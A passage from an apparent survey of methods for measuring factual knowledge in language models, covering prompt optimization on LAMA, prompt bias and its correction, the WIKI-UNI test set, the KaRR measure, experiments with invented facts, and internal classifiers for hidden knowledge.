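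When asked where the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked, BERT answers London, the majority answer, with LPAQA's prompt, Copenhagen with AutoPrompt's, and Oslo, which is correct, with OptiPrompt's. For the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King, the answers are, in the same order, London, Montreal, and Ottawa, which is correct. But when asked who made the SNES-CD, a games console, BERT correctly answers Sony with LPAQA's prompt and IBM with the other two.

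The split also helps to judge later methods. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SPE*, train soft prompts that work in both directions. BERT first proposes 15 candidate answers for the subject, and then the method checks how well each candidate predicts the subject in turn. For subject $s$ and candidate $o$, the final score is

$$\log P(o \mid s) + 0.8 \, \log P(s \mid o).$$

An answer that is likely for every subject scores well on the first term but tends to score badly on the second, because it doesn't point to any particular subject. Accuracy is higher than with P-tuning, the related soft-prompt method, by 4.2 points on the hard facts and 1.5 on the easy ones, the reverse of the pattern for AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. With P-tuning, BERT gives Antarctica as the continent of the Marshall Islands. With the new method, it answers Asia and ranks the correct answer, Oceania, second.

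The LPAQA paper had tested a similar correction on handwritten and mined prompts, with almost no effect. Li and colleagues likewise found that reranking does not help prompts written or mined to predict only the object. That may be why training the prompts for both directions matters.

### Where the gains are

Five of the 41 relations (religion, genre, continent, citizenship and the position a footballer plays) account for two fifths of OptiPrompt's gain. The table compares four of these with four other relations. All scores are accuracies (%), and the last column gives the change from the handwritten template to OptiPrompt on hard facts alone.

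| Relation | Handwritten | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt on a random model | Hard facts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 3.0 → 50.7 |
| genre | 0.8 | 63.6 | 55.3 | 0.3 → 24.0 |
| position played | 0.5 | 44.0 | 41.7 | 0.0 → 4.3 |
| record label | 9.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 12.4 → 15.4 |
| instrument | 7.6 | 23.6 | 10.6 | 7.5 → 1.4 |
| citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 | 0.0 → 39.0 |
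| country | 31.3 | 57.8 | 1.9 | 29.2 → 53.2 |
| place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 14.4 → 14.0 |

For the position played, BERT gets 44.0% right with OptiPrompt, and a network with random weights gets 41.7% right by always giving the majority answer. Majority guessing can therefore explain nearly all of BERT's accuracy, and very few of the hard facts are predicted correctly. The same is largely true of record labels.

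On continents, the random model scores 72.3%, which is the share of the tested places that are in Antarctica. Most of BERT's rise from 25.4% to 86.3% therefore requires no knowledge of geography. But BERT also gets half of the places on other continents right, compared with 3% before. Getting BERT to name a continent rather than a country probably brought out some real knowledge, but it also made guessing easier because there are so few continents.

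For instruments, the optimized prompt raised BERT's overall accuracy from 7.6% to 23.6%, about what it would get by always answering "piano". On the 706 hard facts, however, its right answers fell from about 53 to about 10. With the plain sentence "x plays y", BERT could name some guitarists' and violinists' instruments, and the optimized prompt suppressed those answers. Treating the higher score as a better estimate of what BERT knows about musicians would therefore count many pianists it may know nothing about and leave out dozens of facts it had got right.

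The citizenship and country relations are the best evidence that a search can reveal knowledge, because a network with random weights gets few of these facts right and most of the gain is on hard facts. But raising citizenship accuracy from zero doesn't require an optimized prompt. LPAQA's plain "x is a citizen of y" fits a country name, unlike the handwritten template, and already gets 41.5%. Anyone who noticed that the template didn't fit could have revealed most of this knowledge by rewriting it.

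For birthplaces, where the search gained nothing, the random network scored 0.3%, which suggests that little of BERT's own score comes from giving frequent answers. BERT's correct answers come from its training, which let it either recall facts about particular people or guess from their names.

### Limits of the controls

A gain on an easy fact may come from something BERT had already learned, because "easy" means only that somebody could predict the answer without knowing the fact. With handwritten templates, before any search, BERT gets 41.5% of the easy facts right, a far higher share than of the hard ones. Easy facts include the capital of Sarajevo Canton, which is Sarajevo, and the native language of the Dutch type designer Jan van Krimpen. If a better prompt makes BERT use something it had learned about van Krimpen, the improvement is still a gain on an easy fact. The five sixths and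 two thirds are therefore shares of the gain that *could* be manufactured.

A correct answer on a hard fact can also be a guess. Facts are classed as hard only because three particular predictors missed them. Two of these were randomised networks that had to learn from a few hundred facts per relation, and the third ignores word order. Trained BERT can combine the training facts with what it has learned about language. For example, it may recognise "Hagerup" as a Scandinavian name, and a prompt tuned on politicians may favour capital cities. That combination would make Oslo a likely answer even if BERT had never learned anything about Francis Hagerup. AutoPrompt's answer, Copenhagen, looks very much like this sort of guess, and OptiPrompt's correct answer may be the same sort of guess that happened to be right. Zhong and colleagues also note that the split can't show how the model arrived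 at a particular answer.

Chance differences between random networks are another concern. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, recommends repeating an analysis on many random networks. If $B$ of them give scores $T^{(1)}, \dots, T^{(B)}$ and the trained model scores $T_{\text{obs}}$, the probability of doing so well by chance is estimated as

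$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

The paper applies this test to probes that predict from BERT's layers whether a film review is positive. The probes clearly beat random guessing, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Zhong and colleagues report one score per random model. That hardly matters for a gap as wide as the one between 19.9% and 50.8%, but it makes it difficult to interpret small differences on single relations, such as the two-point difference for the position played.

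The most serious limit is that a random network may greatly understate what a search can learn on a trained one. AutoPrompt's prompts for bishops and pianists already suggest this. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, provide a direct test, although with grammar instead of facts. They tuned a prefix, a soft prompt that acts on every layer, to make GPT-2 name a word's part of speech. They then repeated this with a random part of speech for each word, as Hewitt and Liang had done. The accuracies (%) were:

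| Labels | Trained GPT-2 | GPT-2 with random weights | Always the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real parts of speech | 94.28 | 13.14 | 12.58 |
| Random labels | 74.48 | 7.66 | 6.58 |

On the random network, the prefix barely beats the majority answer, but this result alone understates how much a prefix can learn. On trained GPT-2, the prefix reached 74.48% on the random labels. These labels were invented for the experiment, so GPT-2 can't have learned them from its training text. The prefix must have learned them from the examples, by using the way trained GPT-2 already distinguishes words.

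The comparison with LAMA isn't exact. This prefix had 200 vectors and 116,000 training sentences, while OptiPrompt has five or ten vectors and 800 facts. The labels also belonged to words, many of which presumably occur in both the training and the test sentences. But LAMA has a similar overlap, since names like "football" and "Chevrolet" occur in both its training and test facts. A prompt could therefore exploit such words far better on trained BERT than either random control can show, and 19.9% would then be too low an estimate of what the search contributes.

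A better control would be a network that has learned the language but not the facts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists partly trained models among its alternatives to fully random ones. A copy of BERT saved early in training might already associate "consecrated" with "bishop" but contain little information about individual bishops. However, it would probably have learned some facts, so its correct answers might no longer all come from the search.

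## Asking the question without its subject

A network with random weights lacks both facts and the word associations that a prompt can exploit. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) instead kept the trained network and removed the subject from the question. When both blanks in "___ was born in ___" are mask tokens, nothing identifies a person, so BERT can't use knowledge about a particular person to fill the second blank. Its prediction reflects prompt bias, the tendency of a template to favour certain answers whatever the subject is.

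### What the template favours

Cao and colleagues ran this test on BERT-large with handwritten templates, LPAQA's mined prompts and AutoPrompt's prompts. For each relation, they compared the probabilities in the second blank with the answers BERT gave when the same template contained real subjects. With all three kinds of prompt, the correlation exceeded 0.6 in more than half of the relations. They call BERT's behaviour "guided guessing", meaning that BERT picks from the answers the template favours and the subject only moderately influences the choice.

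But a high correlation doesn't mean that the model has learned few facts. Suppose a test covers 100 people, ten from each of ten cities. The model has learned the birthplaces of half the people from each city and guesses the rest in proportion to the template's preferences. If the template's preference for London is 40%, the model answers "London" 25 times, 5 from learned facts and 20 from guesses. It names a city with a 2% preference 6 times, 5 from learned facts and 1 from a guess. The cities' totals lie on a straight line when plotted against the template's preferences, so the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if the model had learned only a tenth of the birthplaces. The test therefore shows that BERT's guesses follow the template's preferences, but not how often it guesses.

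### A test set with evenly spread answers

Cao and colleagues also built WIKI-UNI, the test set with equally common answers on which soft prompts kept only part of their gains. For each of LAMA's 41 relations, they sampled Wikidata facts with single-token objects and counted how many facts each object had. They then dropped every object with fewer facts than the relation's median and randomly removed facts from the others until each had the median number. If three cities had 2, 10 and 30 facts, the first would drop out and the other two would keep 10 each. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts.

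On average, a relation's five most common answers cover 48.0% of its facts in LAMA but only 7.8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's predictions are nearly as concentrated on WIKI-UNI as on LAMA, with its five most frequent answers making up 52.2% and 57.9% of them, respectively. With the handwritten templates, its accuracy falls from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

Some of that fall may have nothing to do with bias. LAMA's facts come from a collection that matches Wikidata facts with Wikipedia text, whereas WIKI-UNI's come straight from Wikidata, so BERT may have read less about its subjects. It is safer to compare different prompts on the same test set. Xu and colleagues did this with BERT-base, allowing only answers of the right type. They also calculated what each kind of prompt would score on LAMA if BERT always gave the answer that the prompt favours with the subject masked. The accuracies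 (%) were:

| Prompt | Favoured answer every time, LAMA | Real subjects, LAMA | Real subjects, WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 5.2 | 37.1 | 20.0 |
| LPAQA | 6.4 | 38.1 | 19.7 |
| AutoPrompt | 13.5 | 43.9 | 20.6 |
| OptiPrompt | 16.5 | 49.7 | 23.1 |

AutoPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates shrinks from 6.8 points on LAMA to 0.6 on WIKI-UNI, and LPAQA's small lead disappears. This is consistent with the split into easy and hard facts, where AutoPrompt gained little on the hard ones. But WIKI-UNI could hide a real improvement, because AutoPrompt learned to favour LAMA's common answers, and on WIKI-UNI that bias makes it miss some facts it might otherwise have retrieved.

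### One relation in detail

It is hard to tell whether a prompt scores higher because of bias or because it is a better question. For example, when BERT-large has to name the city where a person worked, it gets 11.0% right with the handwritten template "x used to work in y" and 40.3% with the mined prompt "x was born in y", even though the mined prompt is about birthplace.

Cao and colleagues explain the gain by masking the subject in each template and comparing the distribution of answers the model favours with the distribution of true answers in LAMA. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. It is 19.1 for "used to work in" and 2.2 for "was born in". Averaged over all relations, the divergence is 12.3 for handwritten, 10.4 for mined and 10.3 for AutoPrompt prompts, and accuracy rises in the same order. They conclude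 that better prompts match the test set's answer distribution more closely but do not retrieve facts better.

Another of their experiments suggests a more favourable explanation for part of the gain. They put ten solved examples before each question, none with the same answer as the question. For places of work, this raised accuracy with the handwritten template by 26.1 points, to about 37%, and the share of answers that were cities by 71 points. BERT had evidently failed on many of these questions because it didn't name a city. "Used to work in" can also be followed by an industry or a building, while "was born in" calls for a place. A template that makes BERT name cities will move its favoured answers closer to the true ones, so the divergence falls whether the prompt clarifies the question or favours the right cities.

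The examples helped BERT use its knowledge by clarifying the question, but they did little to help it choose among answers of the same type, such as London and Paris. Over all relations, they raised accuracy from 30.4% to 36.2%, but the right answer's rank among candidates of the same type improved for 33% of the facts and worsened for 31%.

### Subtracting the bias

Prompt bias can also hide an answer that the model would otherwise give. BERT-base predicts "Christian" with a probability of about 90% for the template "x is affiliated with the y religion" when the subject is masked. The model also answers "Christian" when the subject is Albanians, for whom LAMA lists "Muslim" as the correct answer. Xu and colleagues tried to recover such answers by removing the template's contribution from BERT's internal representations.

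They run the model twice, once with the real subject $s$ and once with the subject masked, and take the vector that BERT computes for the blank just before its output layer. If these vectors are $V_{t(s)}$ and $V_{t(\cdot)}$, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde{V}_{t(s)} = V_{t(s)} - V_{t(\cdot)},$$

and the output layer turns it into scores for the candidate answers as usual. Because that layer is linear, the score of answer $o$ comes to

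$$\log \frac{P(o \mid t(s))}{P(o \mid t(\cdot))} + b_o + \text{constant},$$

where $b_o$ is a fixed number that the layer adds for each token. Apart from $b_o$, the method therefore ranks answers by how much the subject raises their probability.

Suppose the masked template gives "Christian" 90% and "Muslim" 2%, and naming Albanians changes this to 70% and 20%. "Christian" falls to about four fifths of its original probability while "Muslim" rises tenfold, so ranking the answers by relative change puts "Muslim" first. The corrected model also gives "goaltender" instead of "midfielder" for the ice hockey player Vladislav Tretiak, and names Apple instead of Intel as the developer of iChat.

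These are BERT-base's accuracies (%) after the subtraction, with the change in brackets:

| Prompt | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 32.4 (−4.7) | 24.2 (+4.2) |
| LPAQA | 31.0 (−7.1) | 24.3 (+4.6) |
| AutoPrompt | 33.4 (−10.5) | 24.7 (+4.1) |
| OptiPrompt | 34.1 (−15.6) | 25.7 (+2.6) |

After the correction, OptiPrompt's lead over the handwritten templates on LAMA shrinks from 12.6 points to 1.7. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of the optimized prompts' advantage comes from bias. The result is less clear for BERT-large, where OptiPrompt still leads by 6.4 points on LAMA and 2.2 on WIKI-UNI. The gains on WIKI-UNI also support the old claim that a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the fact. The handwritten templates gain 4.2 points there without any prompt search, which is more than OptiPrompt's lead over them before the correction.

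The corrected LAMA scores are probably too low as measures of knowledge. Suppose BERT has learned that someone is Christian, so that naming the person raises the probability of "Christian" from 90% to 98%, a relative increase of only 9%. If "Buddhist" rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, it has tripled, and the subtraction can rank it first. Xu and colleagues report that up to about 90% of the correct answers lost with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt were ones the template favours, and they attribute the losses to removing inflated accuracy. But the correction would also remove answers that BERT has learned if the template favours them too.

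They also removed every fact whose answer was among the 32 its template most favoured. On the remaining LAMA facts, the subtraction raised accuracy by up to 10.8 points. This test suits the method, because lowering the scores of the favoured answers can hardly reduce accuracy when none of them is correct.

The method also works on Llama 2 7B, a left-to-right model from Meta. With handwritten templates, the model's accuracy rises from 27.5% to 31.9% on WIKI-UNI and falls from 51.9% to 48.4% on LAMA. Even after the correction, a gap of 16.5 points remains between the two test sets, which suggests that WIKI-UNI's facts are harder. Cao and colleagues had concluded that models like BERT aren't reliable sources of facts. Xu and colleagues are more optimistic, provided that testers correct for the bias.

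### A causal view of the bias

Instead of correcting one template, one can average over many. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, derived this approach from a causal diagram of how a benchmark score comes about. The score should depend on the model's ability, but the model's training text and the benchmark have common causes, which can raise or lower the score for other reasons. The diagram yields three biases:

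- *Prompt preference bias* arises because a model does better with wordings that resemble its training text. Depending on the prompt, BERT-large gets between 3.9% and 65.4% right on the languages people speak.
- *Instance verbalization bias* is the same problem with names. BERT-large gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". In all four models tested, fewer than 40% of the predictions stayed the same when the subject's name varied.
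- *Sample disparity bias* arises because some models have read more text related to the benchmark than others. BERT-large leads GPT-2 medium by 16.5 points on LAMA, but by only 9.4 after both have trained on the Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA's facts.

To estimate the effect of model $m$ on the score $E$ for relation $r$, Cao and colleagues average over prompts $p$ and over ways $x$ of writing the facts:

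$$P(E \mid do(M = m), R = r) = \sum_{p} \sum_{x} P(p, x)\, P(E \mid m, r, p, x).$$

The notation $do(M = m)$ means the experimenter sets the model, so factors that normally accompany a choice of model can't influence the result. In practice, the experimenter samples several prompts and names and weights them equally.

They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. With LAMA's own prompts and names, the most common ranking of all eight appeared in 25.5% of the runs. The share was 5.5% with one random wording and name each time, and 68.5% with averaging.

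The ranking is more stable but can still be biased. If every template for birthplaces favours large cities, their average does too. Sample disparity is a different kind of problem from the other two. It matters when comparing the designs of BERT and GPT-2, but a model that has learned more facts because it was trained on more of Wikipedia does know more. Cao and colleagues left optimized prompts out of the diagram on the grounds that tuning adds further unknown correlations, so their correction doesn't directly address AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt.

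### How much the subject adds

Masking the subject shows when a model's prediction doesn't depend on it, but a prediction can also fail to depend on the relation. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used counts from BERT's training text to estimate how predictions are affected by how often an object occurs with the template or with the subject. They compared the most frequent object in each case to the next most frequent one, while controlling for other influences. Being the most frequent object with the template raised the chance that BERT-base would predict it by 12.4 percentage points. Being the most frequent with the subject raised it by 18.5 points, even though many of the test sentences expressed the wrong relation. For instance, BERT completes "Paris is not the capital of ___" with France.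 The estimates assume that the causal diagram behind them includes every important influence, which nobody can check from the counts alone.

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that takes both problems into account. Their Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio, or KaRR, asks how much more probable the right answer becomes when the question names the subject, and how much more probable it becomes when the question specifies the relation:

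$$\text{KaRR}_s = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid r)}, \qquad \text{KaRR}_r = \frac{P(o \mid s, r)}{P(o \mid s)}, \qquad \text{KaRR} = \sqrt{\text{KaRR}_s \cdot \text{KaRR}_r}.$$

$P(o \mid r)$ is the object's average probability when the prompt names other subjects, as in "Dante worked as a ___", and $P(o \mid s)$ is its probability after text that names the subject but doesn't specify the relation. All the probabilities combine several wordings and names. Suppose a model gives "playwright" a probability of 30% when asked for Shakespeare's occupation, 0.5% on average for other people's occupations, and 0.1% after Shakespeare's name alone. The two ratios are 60 and 300, and KaRR is their geometric mean, about 134.

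Dong and colleagues count a fact as known if its KaRR exceeds 22, a threshold they chose so that the share of known facts for GPT-2 XL matched human judgements on a sample. Of 10,691 facts from 600 relations, 12.3% exceeded the threshold for GPT-2 XL and 23.1% for OPT-175B, the largest of the 20 models. In a separate comparison, KaRR's rank correlation with human ratings of GPT-2 XL was 0.43, compared with 0.17 for LAMA's method.

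They also tested whether prompt bias could distort KaRR's scores. For 14 relations, they replaced the correct objects with false ones that GPT-2 XL favours when the template has no subject. Under LAMA's method, the model scored 3.8% on both the false facts and the true ones. Under KaRR, it scored 1.9% on the false facts and 16.9% on the true ones.

KaRR has the same weakness as subtraction when the right answer is common. If a template gives "French" a probability of 60% for people in general, naming a French speaker can raise that probability by a factor of 1.67 at most. For the fact to pass the threshold, the other ratio would then have to be at least 290. A guess based on a name, such as French for Jean Marais, can pass much more easily.

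The score also depends on more than the facts a model holds. LLaMA-13B scores 13.9%, but Alpaca, a version of it trained further to follow instructions, scores 8.2%. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca produces correct facts less reliably. The extra training seems unlikely to have erased two fifths of what the model knew.

### Prompt bias in newer models

Left-to-right models have no mask token, so Saynova, Hagström and colleagues replaced the subject with a pronoun, as in "He was born in" (*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, 2024). They tested 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, taken from earlier research on how models recall facts. For 355 of them (29%), the right answer was among the model's ten most likely answers to the pronoun version. Bias could explain these correct answers, but being in the top ten is a loose criterion, and the model may know many of the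 facts anyway.

Saynova and colleagues also asked about people who don't exist. When they asked GPT-2 XL about the citizenship of the invented Balo Windhair, "Canada" was among its top three answers for five different wordings of the question. An invented name is in some ways a better test than a mask, because the sentence looks normal and the model can't have learned the answer. The name can still suggest a country, so they checked for that separately.

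Experiments on how models process a question suggest one way a template could gain so much influence. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the internal state at the end of one question into another and checked whether the answer changed. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, copying could change the relation being asked about from about layer 10 onward, for example from France's capital to its language. It could change the country only from about layer 20 onward. The other three models, all of similar size or smaller, showed the same order. A model may therefore select a kind of answer before the subject has much effect on the choice, although Agarwal did not measure prompt bias.

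Most of the recent evidence on larger models comes from yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini lean towards "Yes" on some kinds of comparison and "No" on others. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), models favoured whichever letter the instructions used as a sample answer, and simplifying the instructions and restricting the output limited the effect. These biases come from the prompt, but they concern the form of the answer more than which city or religion a template suggests.

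Subtraction and KaRR are hard to apply to many commercial models, because they need internal numbers or probabilities that the companies may not provide. Questions about invented people need only the model's answers. But a current model may decline to answer them, and a refusal wouldn't show which answer the model tends to give when it guesses about a real person.

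## Facts that experimenters taught a model or tried to remove

Nobody can be sure which real facts a model learned from its training text. But if experimenters invent a country and its capital and then train a model on them, they know that the model has seen the fact, how often, and in which words. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used invented facts to separate learning a fact from retrieving it in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*.

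### Same facts, different training histories

Jang and colleagues made up 2,000 pairs of countries and capitals and trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a left-to-right model with 410 million parameters, in two stages. In the first stage, they trained both copies on the same 1,000 pairs, with the same amount of text. The statement-only copy's text gave each pair in sentences like "The capital of A is B." The five-form copy's text gave each pair in that form and in four others: a label ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a short dialogue and a command ("Name the capital of A: B.").

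In the second stage, both copies trained on the other 1,000 pairs, the target facts. They saw identical text, with every fact written as a statement and repeated about eleven times. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of these facts with several requests and averaged the results over eight runs. These are the shares of capitals (%) that each copy gave correctly:

| Request | Statement-only copy | Five-form copy |
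|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |

The statement-only copy would score zero on a benchmark that used only the prompt "- Capital of X:", although it had learned nearly every fact. The score stayed at zero even with four times as much training on the target facts. This is unusually clear support for the first half of the lower-bound argument, that a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the fact.

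The five-form copy, however, had learned to retrieve capitals through only some wordings. "- Capital of X:" differs from one of the forms it was trained on only by a hyphen. The two requests on which it did badly share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any of the five forms.

The last words of the request matter most. Replacing the colon in "- Capital of X:" with "is" raises the statement-only copy's accuracy from 0.0% to 94.8%. Across 16 wordings, accuracy averaged 2% when only the last token matched the training sentence, 42% when the last two matched, 59% when the last three did, and 97% when the last four did. Putting 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request didn't change which requests worked.

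The word "is" adds 95 points, although it contains no information about any country's capital. A very large gain from a small change of wording is therefore not suspicious in itself. This experiment probably exaggerates the dependence on wording, because the model was trained repeatedly on the same sentence for each fact, while BERT's training text was more varied.

### Why the request can't have supplied the answer

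Both copies receive the same request, so any information in it about the capital of X would be available to both. A bias towards common answers can't explain the five-form copy's success either, because every country has its own capital and a model that always gave the same capital would get at most one of the 300 facts right.

The first stage might still have taught the five-form copy something that makes the new capitals easier to guess. Jang and colleagues tested this by changing what the models learned in that stage. The scores are averages over "- Capital of X:" and "The capital of X:":

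| First stage | Accuracy on the target facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.2 |
| Five forms, correct capitals of other countries | 98.5 |
| Labels, wrong capitals of other countries | 68.1 |
| Labels and statements about currencies | 94.4 |

In the third condition, the first stage paired every country with another country's capital. These false facts about other countries can't reveal the capital of X, so the additional right answers must come from what the model learned in the second stage. The score is about 30 points lower than with correct capitals, but the false facts may not be the reason, because this condition also used fewer forms and a different amount of text.

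The comparison between the two copies shows that a model can hold facts it fails to give. It doesn't show that a prompt can bring them out, because the first stage changes the model's weights and a prompt doesn't. The evidence that a prompt can do this comes from changing a colon to "is", which works on the statement-only copy without further training.

### Replacing the state before the answer

Jang and colleagues also found where in the network the two requests diverge. They gave the statement-only copy the request "- Capital of X:". In an early layer, they replaced the vector at the last token, where the model predicts the answer, with the vector the same model computes for "The capital of X is".

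Putting the vector from the successful request into the failing one raised accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. A random vector of the same length left accuracy at 0.0%, so disturbing the network is not enough to raise it. The reverse swap lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

The borrowed vector might already contain the answer, since it comes from a sentence about the same country. Jang and colleagues therefore took it from other sentences:

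| Source of the vector | Accuracy on "- Capital of X:" (%) |
|---|---|
| The capital of the same country | 96.3 |
| The capital of another country | 95.1 |
| A country's currency | 94.6 |
| A country's population | 92.8 |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4 |
| Random | 0.0 |

A vector from "The weather today is" can't contain the capital of an invented country. It seems to put the model in a state where it continues a sentence with a fact, and the model then finds the capital using the country's name earlier in the request.

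Most of the effect comes from one direction, the average difference between the vectors for "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Adding this difference to the vector for the failing request raises accuracy to 92.1%. The researchers used known answers only to choose the layer and the strength of the change, whereas OptiPrompt fits its whole prompt to known answers. So a vector can reveal facts on a large scale, and this one can't have supplied them because of how it was computed, whereas a soft prompt trained on facts could have.

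The network's state during learning also matters. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues kept the training sentences the same but shifted the vector before each capital towards those for other phrasings of the request. They shifted nothing during the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts.

These results come from models of at most about 1.5 billion parameters, which learned the facts through fine-tuning on very uniform sentences. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that learning from ordinary text may work differently. The effect also depends on what the model has already learned about request forms. Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on statements alone, answered 60.3% of the list requests correctly, while Pythia-1.4B answered 4.0%.

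### Answers a model ranks first but rarely gives

For real facts, researchers can't check what a model was taught, but they can look for signs of knowledge other than its answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, say that a model has hidden knowledge if its internal numbers separate right answers from wrong ones better than its output probabilities do. For a question $q$ and a method $S$ of scoring answers, they measure knowledge as

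$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a, \tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[ S(q, a) > S(q, \tilde{a}) \right],$$

where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a right answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$. The score is the share of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher.

They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. They chose questions whose answers are spouses, authors, record labels or manufacturers because these are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 64% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, so they added it from Wikidata. Another language model judged which answers were right.

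The external scores use the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, or the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked. The internal score comes from a linear classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the vector that the model computes for the question and answer together.

On average, the classifier's ranking scored 40% higher than the best external one, from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question was who made the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%, and it never produced the listed answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 tries. The example has two right and four wrong answers, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The plain probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, the model's own judgement of correctness ranked five, and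 the classifier ranked all eight.

For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% under a stricter definition, which also requires that the model never gave the correct answer in any wording and assigned the correct answer a probability below 1%.

### What the classifier may have learned

The classifier learns from known answers, which raises the same worry as a prompt search. Its training set has 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues removed any question that was also in the test set. They chose training questions that the model answers correctly, so that the classifier would learn to tell right from wrong answers to the same question rather than easy questions from hard ones.

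Even with those precautions, the classifier can still learn which record labels and manufacturers are often the correct answer. That can't easily explain the whole gap, because the gap also appears for spouses and authors, whose names repeat much less across questions.

The right and wrong answers also differ in form, which is harder to dismiss. In the training set, the right answers exactly match a Wikidata entry, while the wrong ones were sampled at a setting that makes a model's output more erratic. In the most striking test cases, the experimenters likewise added a Wikidata entry to a list of the model's own samples. A classifier that had learned to recognise tidy database names could rank that entry first without any information about the fact. One could check this by adding to the list the correct answer to a different question, such as another author's name, and seeing how often the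 classifier ranks it first.

The practical benefit was much smaller when the model had to generate the answer itself. The model's most likely answer, built token by token, had an average accuracy of 21.2%. Letting the classifier choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0%. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on answers that the experimenters supplied.

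*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the usual setting, where a model generates the answers, a classifier that used just ten features of the visible answer text did as well as classifiers trained on internal states, or better. The paper also describes a task in which the answer's text contains no clues. The model has to judge where an ant ends up after a series of moves on a grid. For short paths, the internal classifier scored 0.70 and a score based on the model's output reached 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A model can therefore contain some information that its output doesn't fully show, but finding it requires a test that rules out clues in the text.

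*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a different control, another model's internal states. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The classifiers did about as well with the other model's internal states as with the model's own, and the paper suggests this is because models tend to get the same questions right. The control isn't decisive for factual knowledge, since two models may well have learned the same facts. But it does show that successful prediction from a model's internal states need not depend on information that only that model has.

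### Missing facts and failed recall

Calderon and colleagues test whether a model can complete a fact after reading the Wikipedia text that precedes it, a method that needs no trained classifier. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to complete even with this help fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Missing facts are thus a much bigger problem for small models, and BERT-base is only about one-ninth the size of the smallest model here. The facts in this test are harder than LAMA's, but the result is still a reason not to assume that BERT held most of the facts it got wrong.

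Larger models can often retrieve a fact by writing out their reasoning before they answer. In models designed for such reasoning, this recovered 40–65% of the facts they had completed in context but couldn't give directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had failed to complete. Unlike a prompt search, reasoning doesn't draw on a set of known answers, so it can't import answers from one.

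Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps models reach stored facts. They argue against inference as the main explanation because each fact needs only one step, and against lucky hits from more varied answers because the answers became more consistent. However, the comparison is not quite independent evidence for their conclusion, because a fact that is easy to infer from other knowledge is more likely both to pass the completion test and to be answered correctly with reasoning.

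They had also found that phrasing made no significant difference on average, which seems to conflict with the experiment on invented capitals. But the models they tested had probably seen facts requested in many forms during training, as the five-form copy had. The reversed questions that had given the models so much trouble were no harder than direct ones when asked as multiple choice.

Another way to test recall is to give the model a hint, though the hint supplies some of the answer. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers have at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

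Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can still guess Paris from the letter P. To separate knowledge from such guesses, Sok and colleagues chose questions where the first token of the right answer was not among the model's likely candidates. They paired each question with another of the same type, such as two that ask for a city, and swapped the first tokens of their answers. The model had assigned about the same probability to the right and the wrong token. If the first token only helped the model guess, the model should continue either one with about the same confidence.

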